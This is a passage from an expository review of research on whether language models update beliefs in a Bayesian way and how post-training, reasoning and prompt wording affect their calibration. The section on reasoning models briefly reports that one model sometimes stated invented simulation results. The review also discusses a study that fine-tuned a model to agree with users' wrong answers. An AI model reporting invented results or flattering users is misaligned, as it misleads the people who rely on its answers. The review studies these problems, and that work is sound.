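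Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They used simple data such as coin flips, which made exact comparisons possible but which people rarely ask a language model to continue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used ordinary multiple-choice questions instead. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly in one text, so that each answer became part of the prompt for the next. The average probabilities of the options drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five independently sampled answers removed most of the drift, and Kim and colleagues also propose a fine-tuning method to reduce it.

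They acknowledge that stable averages don't prove the martingale property. The property also wouldn't prove that a model uses evidence well. Suppose a model picks option A 70% of the time and then always repeats its first answer. The probability of A jumps to 100% in 70% of the lists and falls to zero in the rest, so the average stays at 70%. This model passes the test even though it treats its first guess as conclusive evidence.

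### A wrong prior or wrong updating

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of models' errors to their priors rather than to how they update. They measured token probabilities in small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Across 50 wordings of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt barely helped the base models, which generally kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Including actual flips in the prompt helped much more. Three flips were enough for a significant improvement, though even 100 did not make the predictions fully match the coin's bias.

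A direct test of updating used a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% for the next 50. The models were compared with a forecaster that keeps a running count of heads, $\alpha$, and of tails, $\beta$, and multiplies both by a discount $\gamma$ before adding each new flip. It predicts heads with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and a lower $\gamma$ gives older flips less weight.

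The best-fitting discount factors ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. At 0.91, the forecaster's total count levels off at about 11 flips, however many it has seen. At 0.31, the latest flip outweighs all earlier ones together. Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, but a factor of 0.31 discounts old flips heavily. A Bayesian who thought the coin's bias might change would also discount old flips, so this experiment can't show whether the models would forget too much with a coin whose bias stays fixed.

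Some invented forecasters show how these faults differ. The "heads-biased" one starts as if it had already seen seven heads and three tails. The "forgetful" one has a discount of 0.5. The "cautious" one calculates the correct Bayesian probability $P$ but reports $0.8P+0.1$, the same pull towards 50% as in the earlier Bayesian Sampler example.

| Forecaster | Prediction after heads, heads, tails | Prediction after tails, heads, heads | Expected next prediction after heads, heads, tails |
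|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Heads-biased | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| Forgetful | 0.438 | 0.813 | 0.438 |
| Cautious | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.577 |

The heads-biased and forgetful forecasters satisfy the martingale property, so neither fault alone can explain the violations that Falck and colleagues found. They also report that replacing their Bayesian forecaster's uniform prior with one that strongly favoured one side barely changed the range in their coin test. The cautious forecaster does violate the property. Its drift is tiny at each step but accumulates, so it would be easier to detect in long continuations than in short ones.

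Larger models don't seem to share this caution. In the coin test of BayesBench, Samanta and colleagues showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, up to 100 flips one at a time and read the token probability of heads after each. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The larger models may have overreacted to the evidence, but the prompt could also explain the result. It asked for a prediction of the next flip, and a model trained to be right should put most of its probability on the more likely side, as the biased coin in the first section showed. An unusual prior could have the same effect. Someone who believed that every coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time would predict heads with 90% confidence after seeing 75 heads in 100 flips.

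It is often impossible to tell a wrong prior from wrong updating using coin flips alone. Suppose a forecaster starts with a uniform prior, sees $k$ heads in $n$ flips, and mistakenly counts every flip twice. The forecaster's probability of heads on the next flip is then $(2k+1)/(2n+2)$, which equals $(k+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$. A Bayesian who started with a weaker prior and updated correctly would give the same probability.

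*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing each change in belief with the model's own assessment of the evidence. For two hypotheses $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, Bayes' rule requires

$$\ln\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\ln\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}=\ln\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

Evidence that is four times as likely under $c_1$ as under the other hypothesis should multiply the odds of $c_1$ by four, whatever they were before. If these are the only two hypotheses, a belief of 50% in $c_1$ should rise to 80% and a belief of 10% to about 31%. The paper measures the correlation between the two sides of the equation over many cases. This removes the effect of the prior but ignores the size of the updates, so a model that always updated half as much as it should would still get a perfect correlation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic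 Play?* (2026) used a similar measure in games with several rounds and found that updating became less Bayesian as the games went on.

*Martingale Score* (2025) instead checks whether a model's prior belief predicts the direction of its update. A positive slope indicates entrenchment, in which beliefs that start high tend to go higher. When the evidence comes from the outside world, however, the score depends on the prior as well as the updating. Suppose a model gives 90% to claims of which 70% are true and 10% to claims of which 30% are true, and then sees conclusive proof in every case. Its high beliefs fall by 20 points on average and its low ones rise by 20, which gives a slope of −0.5 even though every update was correct.

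*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this score to reasoning models choosing experiments, and its findings are hard to interpret for the same reason. The models showed no entrenchment, and the first experimental results seemed to overwrite most of their prior beliefs. This could mean that they overreacted to the data, or that they rightly abandoned overconfident priors.

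### The order of examples

Language models generally change their answer when the same coin flips are given in a different order, which even a forecaster with the wrong prior, or one that counts every flip twice, wouldn't do. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian inference and measure how much worse a model does than a Bayesian by its extra logarithmic score, in bits. For comparison, a forecaster who knows that a coin is fair has a score of one bit per flip.

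The average loss from using one arbitrary order of the examples equals the loss that remains after averaging the model's predictions over different orders, plus the reduction from that averaging, which is never negative. Suppose a Bayesian predicts 0.6, while a model predicts 0.5 with the examples in one order and 0.7 in another. The model loses about 0.03 bits on average relative to the Bayesian. The average of its two predictions is 0.6, which loses nothing, so the whole loss comes from order.

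Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models sequences of random symbols. After 256 symbols of two kinds, the log loss per prediction was 0.020 bits higher than a Bayesian predictor's for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits higher for the 14-billion-parameter one. With four kinds of symbol, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These differences are small, but after 256 symbols, using the observed frequencies as predictions would also be nearly Bayesian.

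Short sequences are more informative. After four heads in four flips, the observed frequency of heads is 100%, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives the next flip an 83% chance of heads. On sequences of four symbols of two kinds, the smaller model's order-averaged predictions were about 0.01 bits from a Bayesian's and about 0.15 bits from the observed frequencies. This is good evidence that the model's method is closer to Bayesian inference than to copying frequencies. It's weaker evidence for the "in expectation" in the paper's title, because averaging over every order makes any forecaster insensitive to order. The meaningful result is the average's closeness to a Bayesian's prediction, but a user normally sees the prediction from only one order.

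Much of the sensitivity to order comes from positional encoding, the part of a model that represents each token's position in the text. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at each example, the variance between orders in Qwen2.5-7B fell by a factor of about 21, though the predictions became slightly worse overall. Removing the position information doesn't work in general, because order is often meaningful. In a task where the first example mattered more than the rest, the same change made predictions much worse.

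The effect of order on practical tasks varies. On MMLU questions with eight examples in the prompt, reordering the examples changed the probability of the right answer only slightly, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, and averaging over 16 orders did not significantly change accuracy. When the models answered factual questions from several passages of evidence, averaging over orders reduced bits per token by about 0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B.

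Models trained specifically for Bayesian prediction are much less sensitive to the order of evidence. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) reports only tiny order effects in one such model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant effect of order on accuracy in a language model fine-tuned on a Bayesian model's recommendations.

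### Reasoning models that calculate the update

Most of these tests measure what a model predicts without writing anything first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether reasoning helps. They invented five worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave the models the prior and every probability needed to interpret the results, so a wrong prior couldn't cause errors. In each round, a model chose an experiment, saw the result and stated a probability for each class. There were up to six rounds.

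All five open models in the test, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, both from 2026, updated badly without reasoning. Their final probability for the correct class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it gave almost exactly the correct probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

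In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so a forecaster has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, had no means of running a simulation. Its responses identified the need for one but sometimes reported invented results. When Filbry and colleagues let it write and run Python code, its probabilities came close to the correct ones. They did not test any newer closed model.

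Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions, where the models must estimate the probabilities themselves. They compared each model's beliefs about the hidden animal with the beliefs implied by its own judgments of how likely each answer was for each animal. Reasoning helped here too, but less. Gemma 4 31B remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

A correct update also may not carry over to a new conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about related future events. When each question had its own conversation, they could construct a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule. Asking all the questions in one conversation reduced this share to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

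### Which versions of the hypothesis survive

No Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable would make exactly the same predictions as the general-purpose models that researchers have tested for order effects. Such a Bayesian's predictions don't depend on the order of the data, whatever its prior, so a single order effect is enough to rule out an exact match.

It is still plausible that language models approximate Bayesian updating on simple data. Chlon and colleagues' results on short sequences are the best support for this, because Bayesian updating and frequency counting lead to clearly different predictions there. But models overshot in BayesBench and updated poorly without reasoning in Filbry and colleagues' experiments, so the approximation doesn't extend to every task. The martingale and order tests on general-purpose models used ones from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence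 of how current frontier models would do.

The success of reasoning models supports the claim that a model that has the prior and the likelihoods can apply Bayes' rule in writing. This is useful, but it differs from the implicit inference that Xie and colleagues proposed, and prompts outside designed experiments rarely supply those numbers. It also remains unclear whether their explanation of where in-context learning comes from is correct. A model could learn to track the structure of documents and still be only roughly Bayesian, and approximately Bayesian predictions could come from some other mechanism.

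## What post-training does to calibration

Base models are often well calibrated, and post-training often makes them less so. Training on text penalises a model when its token probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text, but most post-training rewards include no such penalty.

### Why predicting text favours calibration

Suppose that either of two tokens can come next at many similar places in a text, and a model gives the first a probability of 70% each time. If that token actually appears 60% of the time, the average logarithmic score, or log loss, is $-0.6\ln0.7-0.4\ln0.3\approx0.696$. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. In general, giving probability $q$ to a token that appears with frequency $p$ adds a loss of

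$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is zero only when $q=p$. Training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it tends to remove any miscalibration that a small change to the model can fix.

The early evidence came from multiple-choice questions, where a single token can be the whole answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities a model gave to the options were often well calibrated, and better calibrated in larger models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) lists several more studies in which supervised fine-tuning and RLHF made token probabilities less calibrated.

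### Calibration over the meanings of answers

Calibrated next-token probabilities don't guarantee calibrated answers when a model can word the same answer in several ways, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models are calibrated over the meanings of their answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence, so the model never stated a confidence itself. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the confidence was 70%.

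They ran more than 650 such tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly every test. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they got fewer answers right.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this in three steps. The first is a theorem that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its log loss. One such adjustment would be to reduce the probability of the most likely meaning to 60% whenever it is 70%. The second step is an assumption that training finds every improvement that is easy to learn. The third is that these adjustments are easy only if the model already has a good estimate of which answer its sentence will give. To make "Paris"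 less likely, for example, it has to change the probability of its first token, including openings such as "The" that could lead to several answers. They prove the first step but have only partial proofs for the other two.

If the explanation is right, base models should lose calibration when they reason before answering, because a model usually can't predict what answer a long calculation will produce. They did lose calibration on both sets of mathematics problems, though they became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up far less than 100% of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

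The prediction applies only to questions similar to the training text. On questions about popular misconceptions, a base model can give a myth a probability that reflects how often people repeat it, which is weak evidence of whether it is true.

### How RLHF sharpens a distribution

With $\pi_0(y)$ for the original probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ for the new one and $r(y)$ for the reward, the usual objective in RLHF is to maximise

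$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum measures the distance between the two distributions, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for it. To find the best distribution, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the distance between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term is fixed, so the objective is highest when the distance is zero, at $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimum therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

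Suppose a base model gives answer A 70% and answer B 30%, A's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta=0.5$. Post-training multiplies the odds of A by $e^2\approx7.4$, from 2.3 to about 17, which raises the probability of A to 94.5%. If the base model was calibrated on questions like this one, A is still right only 70% of the time.

A reward gap of 1 is modest. In the usual kind of reward model, it means raters would prefer A about 73% of the time. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 has the same form as Bayes' rule, as if the reward were evidence 7.4 times as likely when A is right as when B is. If raters had that much independent evidence, a probability of 94.5% would be justified. If they prefer A only because they also find it more plausible, the update counts the same evidence at least twice.

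Some preferences leave confidence unchanged. If raters like polite answers, and the model is equally likely to phrase A and B politely, the reward makes the polite versions of both more likely and the split between A and B stays at 70/30. A reward can also favour the less likely answer. If the gap were reversed in favour of B, the probability of A would fall to 24%.

Actual training may not reach the optimum the formula gives, but there is evidence that preference training has this effect. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated. In their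 wider set of post-trained models, the miscalibrated ones were usually overconfident.

If post-training only multiplied the odds by the same factor on every question, the AUROC would not change, and a simple correction could restore calibration. An older comparison suggests that RLHF does more damage than that. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, sampled 12 answers per question from the 7-billion-parameter base and RLHF-trained chat versions of Llama 2 and used the spread of the answers to predict which were right. The AUROC fell from 0.875 for the base model to 0.792 for the chat model on trivia questions, and from 0.778 to 0.681 on questions people had typed into Google.

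Sensitivity to wording explains part of this loss. When Cox and colleagues spread the 12 samples over six rewordings of each trivia question, the chat model's AUROC rose to 0.836, while the base model's hardly changed. Sharpening may also contribute, because if all 12 answers agree, the test can't distinguish an answer with 97% probability from one with 99.9%, even if the model's underlying probabilities rank them correctly.

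Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the chat format attributes it to the model than when it attributes the same answer to the user.

### Rewards for correct answers only

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make overconfidence worse, because a model trained to be right should always give the likelier answer, as with the biased coin in the first section. Suppose a model faces many questions on which answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right otherwise, and it can't tell these questions apart. If it answers A with probability $q$ and gets one point for each right answer, its expected reward is

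$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$$

This is highest at $q=1$, so training pushes the sampled frequency of A towards 100%, but A is still right 70% of the time. Anyone who reads the sampled frequency as confidence will find the model overconfident by 30 points, even though it now answers correctly more often than before.

A penalty for moving away from the original model only softens this. The expected rewards of A and B differ by 0.4, so the RLHF formula with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of A by $e^4\approx55$, which raises its probability from 70% to 99.2%.

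*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone ignores the probability a model states. A model that always answers A and adds "70% confident" gets the same reward as one that adds "99% confident". The derivation therefore predicts that this reward won't correct stated probabilities if they become too high, but it doesn't predict that they will.

Experiments on small models agree with the derivation. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. A measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so most of the overconfidence existed before this training.

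In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left the model overconfident, as measured by the token probability of its final answer. Even before training, the model rarely produced reasoning that ended in a moderately confident answer. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model sometimes produces, so there were few well-calibrated outputs to strengthen. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a different reward avoided the loss of calibration in two small mathematics models without reducing accuracy.

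### The incentive to guess

Most benchmarks, like the verifiable rewards in the first section, score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense credit Kalai and colleagues (2025) with observing that guessing is then always better than abstaining. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, which is more than the zero for "I don't know".

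Kalai and colleagues suggest penalising confident errors more than abstentions. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs $c$ points. A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p-c(1-p)$, which is positive only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The threshold falls to zero if wrong answers aren't penalized.

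A model can guess every time and still be calibrated if it states its real chance of being right, even when that is only 5%. But the usual score gives it no credit for stating its confidence accurately, and a reader who sees only the answer can't tell a wild guess from a well-founded one.

### Training a model to agree with wrong answers

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is another possible cause of miscalibration. Raters may reward agreement whether or not the user is right. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by comparing three versions of Qwen3-8B. One had no further training, one had supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, and one had 750 steps of GRPO. The GRPO reward was 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus a bonus of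 up to 0.5 for confident language.

Sahoo then asked each version 1,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions from MMLU and used the token probability of the chosen letter as its confidence. Sahoo also fitted matrix scaling, a correction to the four option probabilities, on 200 of the questions and measured calibration again on the other 800.

| Training | Accuracy before scaling | ECE before scaling (95% interval) | ECE after scaling |
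|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 0.097 (0.075 to 0.126) | 0.060 |
| Correct trivia answers | 53.9% | 0.099 (0.081 to 0.130) | 0.037 |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 54.9% | 0.103 (0.082 to 0.135) | 0.042 |

The ECE of the sycophantic version was 0.006 higher than that of the untrained version (p = 0.38) and about 0.005 higher than that of the version trained on correct answers (p = 0.41). Neither difference is statistically significant.

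The figures after scaling don't support the title either. Sahoo interprets the difference between 0.042 and 0.037 as damage that the correction can't remove. But the sycophantic version's ECE of 0.042 is lower than the 0.060 of the version with no extra training. Both 0.042 and 0.037 are also close to the limit of what the test can measure. With 800 questions in 11 bins, a perfectly calibrated model of similar accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.04, because the share of right answers in each bin varies by chance.

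Sahoo acknowledges that the effect is not significant and uses "collapse" for the state the trend points towards, but there may be no trend. The experiment also doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless to calibration. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and the paper's main text doesn't report how often it agreed with such errors afterwards. The training may have barely changed the model's behaviour, in which case it could hardly have changed its calibration. Sahoo also calls the starting model "base" but attributes its resistance to the errors to instruction tuning, so the experiment probably compares three post-trained models.

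### How well calibrated frontier models are now

Developers have published so few figures that most evidence on frontier models comes from outside studies of stated probabilities. Four recent studies differ in what the models were asked to give.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, had models forecast events using only information published before July 1, 2026. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) collected forecasts for the tournament's 104 matches. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model how likely it was to settle open conjectures in geometric analysis.

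| Study | What the probability is about | Model | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether an event will happen (287 questions) | GPT-6 Astra | 0.058 |
| | | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.110 |
| *FIFA World Cup 2026* | Whether the model's top pick is right (104 matches) | Gemini | 0.068 |
| | | Grok | 0.097 |
| | | ChatGPT | 0.111 |
| | | Claude | 0.116 |
| Nel | Whether an event will happen (300 questions) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 |
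| | | GPT-5.2-XHigh | 0.395 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | Whether the model will solve a problem (87 problems) | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 0.513 |

GPT-6 Astra's ECE is about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get on this test, since chance alone would produce an ECE of roughly 0.05 to 0.06 with 287 questions in ten bins. Claude Opus 5.5's ECE of 0.110 is probably too high to be due to chance. The two models were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of about 0.17 and 0.18. Wang and colleagues tested eight models both with and without the ability to search for evidence, and search lowered the ECE of seven. The exception was Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller open model, whose ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.139 while its Brier score improved.

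All four agents in the World Cup forecasts were underconfident, which is a counterexample to the idea that models are always overconfident. Their top picks won more often than they predicted. But favourites did unusually well in this tournament, and 104 matches are too few to tell whether the agents were too cautious or the favourites were lucky.

The worst result was in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's average forecast of its chance of solving a problem was 61.7%, but it solved 9 of 87, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.09 it would have scored by forecasting 10% for every problem. It was better at ranking the problems by how likely it was to solve them, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% and 5 of the other 70.

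The way the researchers chose the problems exaggerates this overconfidence. They asked the model for 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Even if its estimates were right on average over all conjectures, the high ones would mostly be overestimates. Of the 87 estimates, 42 fell between 50% and 59%, so the request may also have pushed estimates up to the required minimum. The result shows that a model's own list of problems it can probably solve is unreliable, but not how the model would judge problems that someone else had chosen.

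### Whether reasoning training helps or harms

GPT-5.2-XHigh probably misread the KalshiBench prompt, which may explain why it had the highest ECE. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". The model answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once, so it was probably stating its confidence in whichever answer it gave. The scoring would then treat a correct "no" with 96% confidence as a 96% probability of "yes", which is a very bad forecast. Because the model also wrote by far the most, Nel concludes instead that more reasoning makes calibration worse.

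Other models seem to have done the same some of the time. The table compares the number of "no" answers with the number of probabilities below 50%, which should be about equal. The last column shows average confidence in the more likely side minus accuracy, which is the same under either reading of the instruction.

| Model | "No" answers | Probabilities below 50% | ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
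|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 points |

Claude is the only model whose two counts nearly match, and the only one with a low ECE. In the last column, all five models are still overconfident, but by less than most of the ECEs suggest, and GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst. The models also come from five different developers and differ in much more than how long they reason, so comparing them couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning even with perfect data.

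The case that reasoning training harms calibration is therefore strongest for token probabilities and sampled frequencies, where both the derivation and the small-model experiments support it. Whether it also harms the calibration of stated probabilities is an open question. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts suggest that a heavily post-trained model can be well calibrated. None of these four studies compares the same model's stated probabilities before and after reasoning training, so none measures the effect of that training on them.

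## How the wording of the prompt changes stated probabilities

Small changes to the prompt can move a stated probability by ten points or more, and users can make them even though they can't change how the developer trained the model. Some changes give the model information it lacked, some make it answer related questions together so that the answers have to be consistent with each other, and others change the probability without doing either.

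### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is right. In 2023 this offered an alternative to the token probabilities of chat models, which RLHF had distorted. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that, in models trained with RLHF, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. They estimated those probabilities from ten sampled answers per question, so they were comparing stated confidence with sampled frequency, which RLHF can push towards 100% even when the answer is a guess.

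Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, also helped, while asking for step-by-step reasoning did not. Giving several guesses probably helps because their probabilities can't total more than 100%. For example, a model that names only Sydney as the capital of Australia might state 90% confidence. If it also has to list Canberra and give it a probability, it may lower the first figure.

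A more recent test seems to reverse the 2023 result. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For post-trained models in the usual chat format, the ECE was between 0.11 and 0.42 for the token probabilities of the four answer letters and between 0.41 and 0.71 for stated percentages.

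But the two measures come from different tasks. The token probabilities of the four letters can't add up to more than 100%, while the stated percentages can, because they came from four separate questions, one about each option. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that said 100% every time would have an ECE of 0.75, and the worst of these models did little better than that. Tian and colleagues asked about answers the models had chosen themselves, which is easier. Kim and Kang's finding that a change of context often reversed the ranking is another reason not to call either kind of confidence better in general.

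*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 private questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models had lower Brier scores than the human tester, but a single tester is weak evidence of how models compare with people.

Several models also scored worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline, but this is partly a quirk of the Brier score. On four-option questions, guessing at random and always stating 25% scores 0.1875. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% scores 0.25, which is worse, even though the model is just as well calibrated and more accurate. A model that is right 70% of the time but always gives 95% is overconfident, and it scores about 0.27.

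Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a stated probability reflects both whether the model registers its uncertainty internally and whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. Even a good score doesn't separate the two, and a new prompt may change how the model states its uncertainty without changing the uncertainty itself.

### Reasoning before answering

*ConfidenceBench* reports that more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, whereas step-by-step reasoning did not help in 2023. Training could explain the difference, since researchers in 2023 asked ordinary chat models to write out their steps, while developers have trained many of today's models to reason.

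Other results from 2025 also look contradictory. Yoon and colleagues titled their paper *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. Fu and colleagues, cited in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), state in their title that reasoning makes models more self-confident even when they are wrong.

Reasoning before answering can improve a model's calibration and still make it more confident in its wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without reasoning and states 75% confidence on average. With reasoning, it answers 85% correctly and states 92%. Its overconfidence has fallen from 15 points to 7, but it may well be more confident than before in the answers it still gets wrong. If so, a reader who sees only one of those wrong answers is worse off.

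The benefit of reasoning probably also depends on the question. Reasoning can correct a mistake in a calculation, which can justify higher confidence. There is less to work out in a question such as how likely a drought is to ruin the crops. In Kamath and colleagues' study of such everyday inferences, more reasoning barely changed the models' typical ratings.

### When the prompt already contains the probability

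It is usually hard to say what probability a model should give, but some prompts contain enough information to calculate it. If a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, the chance of drawing red is 99 in 197, or about 50%. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences about someone reaching into such a bag and measured the token probability of each colour as the next word. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%.

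That figure alone isn't much of a fault, because a model trained to be right should name the more numerous colour, as with the biased coin in the first section. The researchers did instruct the post-trained models to match their outputs to the numbers, but a model can follow that instruction only by controlling how often it picks each word. The coin-flipping experiments of Xiao and colleagues showed that models do this badly.

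The effect of word order is harder to justify, because neither the order in which a prompt lists the colours of marbles in a bag nor the names of those colours affects which marble is drawn. Lovering and colleagues report that when the prompt mentioned purple marbles before white ones, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, including those with more white marbles than purple. When white came first, it tended to favour the more numerous colour. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, often favoured the second option.

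On the marble problems, GPT-4o's answers differed from the correct probabilities by an average of about 28 percentage points. A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour, regardless of the proportions, is off by about 11 points, and none of the 12 post-trained models did as well as this rule. On word problems, such as which of two kinds of tree lightning will strike, none of the models even beat a rule that always gives 100% to the more numerous option.

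Lovering and colleagues also found that errors were related to how often the two numbers appear in a large collection of text. The GPT models made smaller errors on marble problems when one number was much more common than the other. This may have little to do with frequency itself. A model that assigns all the probability to the larger number is off by 49 percentage points when the numbers are 49 and 51, but by only 5 when they are 5 and 95, and numbers that far apart probably also differ more in frequency.

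All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results concern token probabilities. When Filbry and colleagues gave newer models all the relevant numbers and let them reason, the models stated almost exactly the right probabilities. To get the chance of drawing red, it is therefore better to ask for it directly than to ask which colour comes next.

### Sampling answers across paraphrases

Most prompts don't contain the right probability, so there is no way to tell which wording gives the best one. Cox and colleagues avoid having to choose by generating several paraphrases of a question, sampling the model's answers to each and pooling them. For example, "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" can become "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" Paraphrases have the same correct answer, so any change in the distribution of the model's answers comes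 from the wording.

The law of total variance separates this effect from ordinary randomness. With $x$ for the question, $\theta$ for its wording and $Y$ for the answer,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,\theta)\bigr]+\operatorname{Var}_\theta\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid x,\theta\,]\bigr)$$

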